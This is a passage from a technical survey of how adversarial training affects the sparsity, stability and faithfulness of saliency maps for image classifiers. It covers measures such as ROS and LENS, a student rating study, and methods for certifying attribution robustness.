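Interest in adversarial training as a source of explanations began with plots of loss gradients in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, and only rescaled and clipped the gradients before plotting them. The gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people notice, while those of naturally trained networks looked like noise.

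They also altered images far beyond the perturbation limit used in training, by up to 50 times as much on Restricted ImageNet. When the changes followed the gradient of an adversarially trained network, the images came to resemble another class, whereas those made with a naturally trained network looked like noisy copies of the originals.

Tsipras and colleagues reasoned that people ignore image changes as small as those allowed in training, so a network that learns to ignore them must rely on features closer to the ones people use. They did not measure how closely the gradients matched the images, and they described the experiments as "only exploratory".

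Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, supplied a measure. With $g(x)$ as the gradient of the predicted class's score, they defined the alignment of map and image as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, g(x)\rangle|}{\|g(x)\|_2}$$

This is the length of the image vector multiplied by the absolute cosine of its angle with the gradient. For a binary linear classifier that predicts the class from the sign of $w^\top x$, it equals the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. Such a classifier can become harder to attack only if its weight vector becomes more like the images.

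For a ReLU network, the score near an image is $\langle x, g(x)\rangle$ plus a constant that comes from the biases. The estimated distance to the boundary is at most the alignment plus two terms, one for the biases and one for the difference between the gradient of the winning score and the gradient of its lead over the closest rival. If those terms are large, a network can be robust even when its alignment is low.

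Etmann and colleagues tested the relationship by training 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven levels of robustness. They made the networks robust with Drucker and LeCun's penalty on the squared gradient, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about adversarial training. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median size of the smallest successful attack, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

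For individual images, robustness and alignment were strongly correlated on MNIST but had no visible correlation on ImageNet. On ImageNet, then, a prediction's resistance to attack does not indicate whether its attribution map will resemble the photograph. The product $\langle x, g(x)\rangle$ also had a median near zero on ImageNet, so about half of the gradients were closer to a negative of the photograph than to the photograph. The alignment formula does not distinguish these cases because it takes the absolute value of the product.

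Moderate alignment does not make a map stable either. The two-pixel classifier has an alignment of 0.51 at both images, but its map reverses between them.

### Sparse maps from ignoring weak pixels

A simple data model from Tsipras and colleagues helps explain why the maps become sparser. The label is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong pixel equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the other $d$ pixels is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and a small mean of $\eta$ times the label.

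Suppose there are 10,000 weak pixels and $\eta = 0.04$. A classifier that averages them is right more than 99% of the time, because the noise nearly cancels. But an attacker who shifts every weak pixel by 0.08 reverses the sign of their average, and accuracy drops below 1%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarially training a linear support vector machine gives 95% accuracy with or without this attack, the same as using the strong pixel alone.

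The gradient map of a linear classifier is its weight vector. A classifier that averages the weak pixels has a map with a Gini index near 0, while one that uses only the strong pixel has a map with an index near 1. The second map is much easier to read, but it belongs to a different classifier, which makes about one more mistake in every 20 images.

Chalasani and colleagues show how training gets there. They define the strength of a pixel, $a_i$, as the average of $y\,x_i$. In a one-layer network, consider a pixel that is independent of the others once the label is known, and whose weight has the correct sign. An average training step changes the size of that weight by at most a positive factor times

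$$a_i - \epsilon$$

The weight therefore shrinks if the pixel's strength is below the attacker's budget. In the example, the budget is 0.08, the weak pixels have a strength of 0.04, and the strong pixel has a strength of 0.9. With natural training the budget is zero, so even very weak pixels can keep their weights.

The proof covers only one-layer networks, but the effect also appeared in convolutional networks. The table compares adversarial training to a 1-norm penalty on the network's weights, the traditional way to make a model sparse. Both columns show changes from natural training, and the Gini index is computed on IG maps.

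| Data set | Training | Rise in Gini index | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| | 1-norm of weights | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 0.06 | 4.7 |
| | 1-norm of weights | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0.081 | 0.57 |
| | 1-norm of weights | 0.022 | 1.51 |

With DeepSHAP, another attribution method, adversarial training raised the index by 0.06 on MNIST and 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST. For logistic regression on two tabular datasets, penalising the weights worked about as well as adversarial training. In deep networks, sparse maps don't seem to depend on sparse weights.

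### A theorem for two-layer networks

Lunk and colleagues extended the theory to ReLU networks with one hidden layer in October 2026. Their theorem concerns a problem with two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and training that minimises

$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \big[\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \Delta_\epsilon(x_i)\,\big] + \lambda R(\theta)$$

Here $\Delta_\epsilon(x_i)$ is the most an attacker can move the score of image $x_i$ towards the wrong class within the budget $\epsilon$, and $R$ is weight decay. When the budget is small, $\Delta_\epsilon(x_i)$ is about $\epsilon\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1$, for the same reason that a pixel budget amounts to a 1-norm penalty in Gong and colleagues' work.

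The theorem describes the limit in which the numbers of training images and hidden neurons grow without bound, while $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero at the same rate. One permitted schedule uses as many neurons as images and sets $\epsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$, so the budget is 0.1 for 1,000 images and 0.01 for a million. Along a subsequence, the trained networks approach a function with the lowest achievable average loss. If several functions tie for the lowest loss, the limit is one that minimises

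$$\mathbb{E}_x \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 + \alpha\,[f]$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit of $\lambda/\epsilon$, and $[f]$ is the smallest weight-decay cost at which an infinitely wide network can represent $f$. The first term favours gradients that are zero at many images and involve few pixels at the rest.

Lunk and colleagues illustrate such ties with two-dimensional data. In a central square both labels are equally likely, so every boundary through it is equally accurate. Natural training produced a jagged boundary. When adversarial training limited the perturbation of each coordinate separately, the boundary was mostly horizontal and vertical pieces, where the gradient involves a single coordinate. With a Euclidean limit, the boundary ran diagonally.

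The theorem explains only part of what happens in practice. In the limit, training never lowers accuracy to gain sparsity, whereas the classifier that uses one strong pixel is sparse but less accurate. Training also favours small gradients in this limit only among functions that tie for the lowest average loss. Cross-entropy allows no such ties, because it is strictly convex in the score and so only one function can minimise its average. Ties can occur with a loss such as $|f(x) - y|$, under which every score from 0 to 1 is equally good when both labels are equally likely.

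The proof doesn't cover deep networks or problems with more than two classes. It also applies to a variant of adversarial training that matches the original version by Mądry and colleagues only for special losses, which don't include cross-entropy. Lunk and colleagues say that extending the analysis to the original version seems challenging, but they expect a similar penalty to appear.

### Measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

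The experiments go beyond the theorem. They measure sparsity with Hoyer's index, which for a map $g$ with $d$ values is

$$\frac{\sqrt d - \|g\|_1 / \|g\|_2}{\sqrt d - 1}$$

Hoyer sparsity, like the Gini index, doesn't depend on the map's scale. It is 0 for $(2, 2)$ and 1 for $(5, 0)$. In two-layer networks trained to distinguish frogs from ships in CIFAR-10 photographs, it was about 0.12 after natural training, with or without weight decay. With cross-entropy loss, ordinary adversarial training raised it to 0.20, and the objective from the theorem raised it to 0.22.

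Lunk and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, five for each setting, and used adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks from an earlier project for ImageNet. On both data sets, networks trained with a larger pixel budget had smaller gradient 1-norms, sparser maps and lower accuracy on unaltered images. Small budgets already made the maps sparser, while accuracy stayed close to that of naturally trained networks. Most gradient values were tiny, though very few were exactly zero.

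One of their measures counts the gradient values below a fixed threshold, so it would rise even if the whole gradient only shrank. The rise in Hoyer sparsity is better evidence because shrinking the whole gradient doesn't change Hoyer sparsity.

The clearest test of the cause was training the CIFAR-10 networks against alterations of limited Euclidean length. This changed robust accuracy and the 1-norm of the gradient, but Hoyer sparsity fell as the attacker's budget grew. Stronger weight decay had very little effect on sparsity. A developer who wants sparse maps from adversarial training therefore has to limit the attacker's change to each pixel, as the 1-norm argument predicts.

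### Steadier under noise, less steady relative to the output

The case against explanation penalties depends on stability as well as sparsity. In March 2026, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi reported less favourable results on stability in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. For each of three data sets, they trained one version of a network naturally, one adversarially, and one adversarially with a smoothing block inside the network.

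The smoothing block takes the activations after the first convolutional or residual block and blurs each channel with a 3-by-3 Gaussian filter. A learned layer mixes the blurred channels, and the network adds the result to the original activations. This is meant to damp rapid variations between neighbouring positions, which can make the input gradient jump.

| Data set | Measure | Natural | Adversarial | Adversarial and smoothing |
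|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Robust accuracy | 9.5% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Robust accuracy | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | Robust accuracy | 1.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |

The drop of 25.5 points on ImageNette is unusually large for a budget of one grey level, and the model gained little robust accuracy in return. Gong and colleagues used a nominally larger budget on the same data set with a different network, and their accuracy rose slightly. So the ImageNette figures may reflect this training run more than adversarial training in general.

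Bhusal and colleagues measured stability in two ways, using 1,000 images from each data set that all three networks classified correctly. The first test adds random noise to an image and compares the attribution maps for the original and noisy versions using structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. Natural training did worst on all three data sets. Adversarial training did better, and smoothing generally improved the result further, most on ImageNette.

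Relative output stability (ROS), the second measure, comes from Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. For a map $A$ and logits $h$, it is

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\big\|\big(A(x) - A(x')\big) / A(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|h(x) - h(x')\|,\; \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

The maximum runs over nearby images with the same predicted class. The numerator divides pixel by pixel, so it gives the relative change in each score. The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A high value means the map changes a lot compared with the logits, so lower is better.

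| Data set | Map | Measure | Natural | Adversarial | Adversarial and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Gradient | Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | | ROS | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | IG | Gini index | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| | | ROS | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient | Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | | ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | IG | Gini index | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
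| | | ROS | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette | Gradient | Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | | ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| | IG | Gini index | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| | | ROS | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training raised sparsity but worsened ROS in all six comparisons. Smoothing kept nearly all of the sparsity and reversed part of the worsening in ROS each time, from almost none for gradient maps on CIFAR-10 to about three quarters on ImageNette. By these figures, smoothing never returned ROS to the level of natural training. However, the paper also gives a second value for IG on CIFAR-10, 4.16 instead of 4.36, which would be slightly better than natural training.

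The choice of filter also mattered. On Fashion-MNIST, a median filter lowered the ROS of gradient maps to 10.01, below its value under natural training, but raised the ROS of IG maps to 11.94, well above its value under adversarial training without smoothing. On ImageNette, mean and median filters both gave lower ROS than natural training for both kinds of map.

### How much of the trade-off is arithmetic?

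The higher ROS is consistent with the completeness inequality, since adversarial training stabilizes the logits without directly stabilizing the map. But ROS can rise without the map becoming less stable. For example, if training halves the relative change in the map and cuts the change in the logits to a quarter, ROS doubles even though both are more stable.

Sparsity has a similar effect. Suppose one map changes from $(0.50, 0.50)$ to $(0.49, 0.51)$ and another from $(0.99, 0.01)$ to $(0.98, 0.02)$. Every score changes by 0.01, which is 2% of each score in the first map but doubles the small score in the second. The Euclidean length of the relative change is about 35 times as large for the sparser map, although few users would care about the low-scoring pixel that causes the difference.

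Agarwal and colleagues designed ROS to compare explanation methods. They applied seven, including a random control, to the same models of financial and criminal-justice records, so the change in the logits was the same for every method. When ROS is used to compare two networks, the logits change by different amounts, so part of the reported trade-off may come from the ROS formula. The similarity test points in the opposite direction from ROS, and neither test included an attack on the attribution map.

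Another possibility is that a much smaller perturbation budget would have been enough. Chalasani and colleagues trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 as Bhusal and colleagues, but with a budget of 1.0, which must mean one grey level out of 255. This raised the Gini index of IG maps by 0.08 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Bhusal and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 levels, which raised the index by 0.10 and lowered accuracy by 10.4 points.

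Bhusal and colleagues also checked faithfulness by replacing the highest-scored pixels with values filled in from their surroundings and measuring how much performance fell. Adversarial training improved the faithfulness score for both gradient and IG maps on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette it improved the score for IG maps and left it unchanged for gradient maps, and on Fashion-MNIST it lowered the score slightly. Smoothing improved the score for gradient maps on all three data sets but did not improve it for IG maps on any of them.

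### What 65 students thought of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues tested whether people notice the difference by showing gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student saw 20 images, ten from Fashion-MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10, with a map from each of the three networks, in random order and without labels. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

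| | Natural | Adversarial | Adversarial and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Most of the improvement came from adversarial training. Smoothing added 0.34 points to sufficiency but only 0.06 to trust. Even the best average was not far above the neutral midpoint of 3. Students often commented that the natural maps were too noisy and that the adversarial ones were sharper but incomplete.

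The students were specialists looking at images only 28 or 32 pixels wide, so doctors reading scans might judge differently. The students also could not check which pixels the network had used. They said the adversarially trained networks' maps inspired more trust, even though those networks made about twice as many mistakes as the naturally trained ones on both data sets.

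## How far can measured attribution robustness be trusted, and can it be guaranteed?

A top-k intersection of 80% after an attack means that the attack displaced a fifth of the top pixels in a limited number of steps. A better attack might have displaced more. A map's robustness depends on the worst alteration within the budget, so a score from an attack is only an upper bound on it.

### Weak attacks give high scores

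When Chen, Guo and colleagues tested R2ET, their penalty on ranking changes, they attacked every network in two ways. One attack narrowed the gaps between the top pixels and the rest, and the other maximised the Euclidean distance between the two maps. Chen, Guo and colleagues report these top-k intersections:

| Data set | Training | Ranking attack | Distance attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Natural | 59.0% | 64.0% |
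| ADHD | Natural | 45.5% | 81.1% |
| ROCT | Natural | 71.9% | 77.7% |
| | Curvature term only | 78.9% | 78.0% |
| | R2ET | 79.3% | 70.9% |

On the ADHD brain graphs, the undefended network looks fairly safe if it is tested only with the distance attack. On ROCT, a medical image dataset where the explanation scores 512 internal neurons instead of pixels, the choice of attack changes the order of the methods. R2ET scores seven points higher than natural training under the ranking attack. But if each network is judged by the lower of its scores under the two attacks, R2ET falls a point below natural training, and the curvature term alone is clearly best.

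An attack on a ReLU network can also fail because the second derivatives are zero, unless the search replaces ReLU with softplus. For the two-pixel classifier $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(0.51, 0.50)$, a search without softplus never moves, so the top-1 intersection stays at 100%, even though one in eight random alterations within a budget of 0.01 reverses the map. Random noise is therefore a useful check on any attack, since a search that does less damage than noise isn't working.

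The choice of test images also affects measured robustness. Chen, Wu and colleagues averaged their scores over the images that each network classified correctly, so on Flower the average covers 118 photographs for natural training and 112 for IG-SUM-NORM. That difference is small, but if a network loses 20 points of accuracy, its average may cover mostly easy images. Accuracy has to be reported with any robustness score anyway, because a network can have very stable maps and classify no better than chance.

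Results for one attribution method may not carry over to another. On MNIST, the ranking attack left 59.0% of the top pixels in place in a naturally trained network's gradient maps and 82.8% in its IG maps. On Adult, a table of census records, R2ET scored higher than natural training with gradients (92.1% to 87.6%) but lower with IG (54.0% to 71.8%). *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that current measures confuse the weaknesses of the attribution method with those of the network, and proposes a measure that doesn't rely solely on adversarial inputs. Differences in network size and budget also make scores from separate papers hard to compare.

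### When every top pixel moves one place

Top-k intersection and rank correlations compare maps pixel by pixel. If the bright part of a map moves slightly, the score can drop sharply even though a viewer sees the same picture. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) proposed measures called LENS (for "locality-sensitive") that still count bright pixels as matches when they have moved only slightly.

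Let $S$ be the set of top $k$ pixels before the attack and $T$ the set afterwards. $N_w(S)$ contains every pixel within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of a pixel in $S$. Then

$$\text{LENS precision} = \frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}, \qquad \text{LENS recall} = \frac{|N_w(S) \cap T|}{k}$$

Precision is the share of the original top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby, and recall is the share of the new top pixels that lie near an original one. With $w = 0$, both equal the ordinary top-k intersection.

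Take a single row of 20 pixels in which the top three are numbers 2, 5 and 8, and let $w = 1$.

| Top three after the attack | Top-3 intersection | LENS precision | LENS recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 9 (each moves one place) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 (all gather at the first) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 15, 16, 17 (all move far away) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-3 intersection scores the one-place shift as low as the complete relocation. LENS gives them different scores, although recall alone would not reveal the loss of two of the three original regions in the second row. Before computing rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues replace each pixel's score with the average over its neighbourhood.

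On naturally trained MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, an attack on IG maps lowered top-k intersection to about 40%, while LENS precision with $w = 1$ stayed above 90%. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the usual measures exaggerate fragility so much that random noise can look like a strong attack. Adding one fixed noise pattern to every image left 59% of the top pixels in place on MNIST and 53% on Fashion-MNIST. Deliberate attacks by Chen, Wu and colleagues on networks of the same design left 47% and 39%.

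However, the comparison with noise holds only for these two data sets. On Flower, random noise left at least 82% of the top pixels in place, while the deliberate attack left 8%.

LENS has the opposite weakness, because it can give unrelated maps high scores. If the top 100 pixels of two MNIST maps were scattered at random over the 784 positions, their top-k intersection would be about 13%, but their LENS score with $w = 1$ would be roughly 70%. For the top 1,000 pixels of a 227 by 227 ImageNet image and $w = 3$, the figures are 2% and roughly 60%. Real maps are more clustered, which changes these baselines, but a LENS score of 70% on ImageNet is not strong evidence of stability.

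Kamath and colleagues also suggest choosing top pixels that are not close neighbours, so the selection covers several parts of the object. For one flower photograph, this raised LENS precision with $w = 2$ from 62% to 93%. But the neighbourhoods of 1,000 spread-out pixels can cover most of a 16,384-pixel photograph, so a high score is expected.

A survey tested whether people agree with LENS by showing participants pairs of maps from before and after an alteration. Of the answers, 70% were counted as agreeing with LENS and 30% as agreeing with top-k intersection. The 70% included answers from people who found the two maps dissimilar but thought both were related to the image, and from people who preferred the altered map. The survey is therefore weak evidence of whether the maps looked the same.

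### What happens to the earlier comparisons

When Kamath and colleagues used LENS, adversarial training and IG-SUM-NORM still produced more stable IG maps than natural training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, GTSRB and Flower. LENS mainly changes the size of the benefit, since a naturally trained network that already scores above 90% has little room to improve.

On ImageNet, the conclusion depends on the measure. Kamath and colleagues added random noise to about 500 images and compared a naturally trained ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. The table includes LRP, which passes relevance scores back through the layers as DeepLIFT does, and GradSHAP, which averages gradients over several baselines. LENS uses $w = 3$.

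| Attribution method | Top-k, natural | Top-k, adversarial | LENS, natural | LENS, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 38% | 17% | 79% | 72% |
| Gradient times image | 33% | 17% | 78% | 73% |
| LRP | 10% | 24% | 25% | 41% |
| DeepLIFT | 29% | 56% | 76% | 97% |
| GradSHAP | 23% | 17% | 65% | 73% |
| IG | 26% | 19% | 71% | 73% |

Kamath and colleagues conclude that the advantage of adversarial training disappears on larger data sets. Top-k intersection supports this, with natural training scoring better for four of the six attribution methods. But adversarial training scores better for four of the six when robustness is measured with LENS, and the order for integrated gradients reverses. None of these figures comes from a deliberate attack.

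LENS also needs a stronger test. When Kamath and colleagues modified the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues to target LENS precision, it did less damage than the original attack, even by that measure. An attack that targets a measure directly should lower it at least as much as one that targets something else, so the modified attack evidently didn't find the worst alterations. The high LENS scores are therefore upper limits, and the worst-case scores could be much lower.

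### Enclosing every gradient in a neighbourhood

A certificate is a proof that no alteration within the budget can change the attribution map by more than a stated amount. The worst possible change therefore lies between the largest change an attack has found and the certified limit.

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, compute such limits with interval arithmetic. Instead of one value for each pixel, they start with the lowest and highest values that the budget allows, and carry both through the network. The two-pixel network $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ shows the steps at $(0.51, 0.50)$:

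| | Budget 0.004 | Budget 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 0.506 to 0.514 | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| Pixel 2 | 0.496 to 0.504 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| Input to the ReLU, $x_1 - x_2$ | 0.002 to 0.018 | −0.01 to 0.03 |
| Slope of the ReLU | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Gradient for pixel 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Gradient for pixel 2 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The ReLU stays on for every permitted image under the smaller budget, which proves that the map is always $(1, 0)$. With the larger budget, the ReLU may switch off, and the method can only bound each gradient between 0 and 1.

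In a larger network, suppose the inputs to a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ lie within $r$ of a central value $\mu$. The outputs lie within $|W|r$ of $W\mu + b$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. An activation function such as ReLU never decreases, so the program can apply it to the two ends of each interval. In the backward pass, both the gradient from the layer above and the slope of the activation are intervals. The program multiplies their ends in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest products. The calculation takes about as much computation as four forward passes.

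The resulting box is guaranteed to contain every possible gradient, but it may be much too large. In the example with the larger budget, the two gradients always add up to 1, but the box includes $(1, 1)$ because the calculation treats their intervals as independent. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

The width of the box can also serve as a training penalty:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\, \ell(x,y;\theta) + \alpha \sum_i \big(v_i^U - v_i^L\big) \Big]$$

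Here $v_i^L$ and $v_i^U$ are the lower and upper limits on the loss gradient for pixel $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. For the class score of the two-pixel maximum, the widths between these limits add up to 2 with a budget of 0.01, while for a linear classifier they add up to 0. The penalty therefore reflects a nearby kink that does not show up in the Hessian at the original image, and computing it requires no attack. A very strong penalty makes the network linear. Like other penalties on absolute size, this one falls if the whole gradient shrinks.

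### What the interval method has certified

The networks in these experiments are small. For MNIST, Wicker and colleagues used a fully connected network with two hidden layers, and a convolutional network with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 neurons. They used the same convolutional design for 28-by-28-pixel medical images. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, they trained the medical image networks with a budget of 0.01 and tested them with 0.025, or about six grey levels.

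| Data set | Loss of accuracy with certified training |
|---|---|
| MNIST | About 2% for each 0.01 of training budget |
| Chest X-rays | 3% |
| Skin conditions | 5% |
| Blood cells | 20% |

On the blood cells, the share of images with a certificate rose from 0% to 73%. On the chest X-rays, the naturally trained network resisted the attacks well, but Wicker and colleagues could not certify it. Certification can fail even when no successful attack exists, because the intervals may be too wide.

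These certificates also prove only that an attacker can't make the map resemble any of 20 target pictures, each with a bright square in one corner, so the map could still change in other ways. For the fully connected MNIST network, the guarantee holds for every possible image, but the corners of MNIST images are normally black and so provide little information for classifying digits.

Wicker and colleagues also tested against untargeted attacks, and set the limit on the gradient's change at twice its original length. The reversal from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ would be acceptable, because it is a change of only 1.41 times that length.

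In a comparison on MNIST with a budget of 0.0125, the old penalty on the squared gradient gave the second-best certificates, well behind those from certified training. Training that certifies only the predictions also narrowed the gradient intervals on chest X-rays, but left them about a hundred times as wide as the gradient penalty did. The method doesn't handle pooling or batch normalisation, and for a network as large as VGG-16 the intervals become too wide to prove anything useful.

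### Bounds that assume a smooth map

Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, can handle larger networks because they assume that the map $A$ changes linearly within the budget. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the map with respect to the pixels, which for a gradient map is the Hessian. Under the linearity assumption, a Euclidean budget of $\epsilon$ limits the change in the map to $\epsilon$ times the spectral norm of $J$. For a per-pixel budget, finding the exact worst case would be computationally intractable, so they bound the change by $\epsilon$ times the square root of the sum of the absolute entries of $JJ^\top$.

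Because of the assumption, these bounds are estimates, not certificates. Like any estimate based on the Hessian at a single image, they can miss a nearby kink. Wang and Kong replace ReLU with softplus, but that helps only if the resulting function is smooth enough. For the smoothed two-pixel classifier with $b = 1000$, the bound on the gradient's change is 0.001, but the gradient actually changes by 1.41.

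In the tests with a Euclidean budget, up to 6.2% of the attribution maps of altered images fell outside the bound. The budgets were 0.05 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, which is less than half a grey level per value if the alteration is spread evenly. The alterations came from a standard attack on predictions, so an attack on the maps might have broken the bound more often. Multiplying the bound by a correction factor, measured at one altered copy of each image, made it cover all the tested maps, but this doesn't guarantee that it covers untested ones.

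For every tested map, the angle between the IG maps before and after an attribution attack stayed within the bound under a per-pixel budget. The table gives this angle, averaged over the test images, next to the average bound. The budget was 0.05 for a seven-layer network on MNIST and 0.1 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | MNIST, attack | MNIST, bound | CIFAR-10, attack | CIFAR-10, bound |
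|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 15° | 39° | 27° | 45° |
| IG-NORM | 16° | 32° | 22° | 35° |
| AdvAAT | 11° | 26° | 29° | 39° |
| ART | 13° | 64° | 31° | 36° |
| TRADES | 16° | 33° | 23° | 36° |
| TRADES with cosine penalty | 18° | 27° | 23° | 35° |

On MNIST, ART has the second-smallest angle under attack but by far the largest bound. Either a better attack could change its maps much more, or the bound is especially loose for that network, and the experiment doesn't show which. The cosine penalty has the largest angle under attack on MNIST but nearly the smallest bound.

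Chen, Guo and colleagues derive a limit that doesn't assume a linear map. The order of pixels $i$ and $j$ cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \frac{h_{ij}(x)}{\max_{x'} \|H_i(x') - H_j(x')\|_2}$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the gap between their gradients, $H_i$ is a row of the Hessian, and $x'$ runs over the neighbourhood. For the smoothed two-pixel classifier with $b = 10$, this gives 0.0071, which is the distance at which the two pixels really do tie. With $b = 1000$, it gives 0.0014, only a fifth of that distance. In a deep network, the difficulty is finding the largest curvature in the whole neighbourhood, and their experiments measured resistance to attacks instead of certified distances.

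### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the network's internal structure, so it works for large networks and any attribution method. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise to an image many times and compute a map for each noisy copy. They then mark the top $K$% of pixels in each map as important and the rest as unimportant. If a pixel gets the same mark in more than a share $\tau$ of the copies, the method certifies that mark. Otherwise it abstains. The certificate covers every alteration with a Euclidean length below

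$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Because the program estimates the shares from samples, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence instead of absolute certainty.

At $(0.51, 0.50)$, with $\sigma = 0.1$, the first pixel of the two-pixel maximum ranks first in only 53% of noisy copies. With $\tau = 0.75$, the method abstains on both pixels, as it should for a map that reverses so easily. At $(0.9, 0.1)$, the first pixel nearly always ranks first, so the method certifies both.

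The guaranteed distances can be small compared with the changes allowed in most attribution attacks. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.75$, for example, $R$ is 0.17, whereas changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8 grey levels gives a change of length 12. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the network perform worse on the noisy copies.

Anani and colleagues certified maps from 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, including a ResNet-152 and a ViT, which are far larger than the networks interval bounds can handle. LRP and RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image, gave the best balance of certified pixels, localisation and faithfulness. The certificate covers only the smoothed, two-level map, so a user who looks at an ordinary gradient map gets no guarantee.

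Earlier certificates, such as the one for Euclidean alterations in *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), give a single bound on similarity for the whole map. Anani and colleagues object that a few unstable pixels can dominate this number. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), Jin, Xue and colleagues criticise existing certificates for relying on heavily smoothed classifiers and often giving weak guarantees. They define stability probabilistically and found that mild smoothing gave a better trade-off between this kind of stability and accuracy.

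## Does a stable, clean map describe the model truthfully?

A certificate can prove that a map will barely change, but not that the map is faithful, meaning that it shows which pixels the classifier relies on. A map can also look right to people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) follows them in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

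Even with two pixels, a map can be stable, plausible or faithful without being all three. Suppose again that pixel 1 shows background and pixel 2 shows the object, and that no pixel may change by more than 0.01.

| Classifier and image | Map | Stable? | Highlights the object? | Shows what the classifier uses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, any image | Gradient, (1, 0) | Yes | No | Yes |
| $x_1$, any image | The same picture every time, (0, 1) | Yes | Yes | No |
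| $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at (0.50, 0.51) | Gradient, (0, 1) | No | Yes | For tiny changes only |
| $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at (0.85, 0.90) | IG from black, (0, 0.90) | Yes | Yes | In part |

The gradient map in the first row looks wrong because the classifier is wrong, so a developer can learn about a real fault from it. The last row is more misleading. IG attributes the whole score of 0.90 to the object, but blacking out the object lowers the score only to 0.85. That is still above class B's score of 0.3, so the label would stay the same without the object.

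Maps of large models can also be informative when they look wrong. *GLIMPSE* (2025) describes a vision-language model that answered correctly while its map highlighted the surface and lines of a sports court, whereas people had attended to the players. The lines may still be good evidence for the answer. A sparse explanation may also have to leave out part of what the model does, a tension that *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes.

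### A true account of a simpler model

Explanation penalties can do more than tidy up the map, because they change the classifier and leave the attribution method alone. For example, if training turns $\max(x_1,x_2)$ into $(x_1+x_2)/2$, the map becomes constant. It is also exactly right, since blacking out either pixel lowers the score by half that pixel's brightness.

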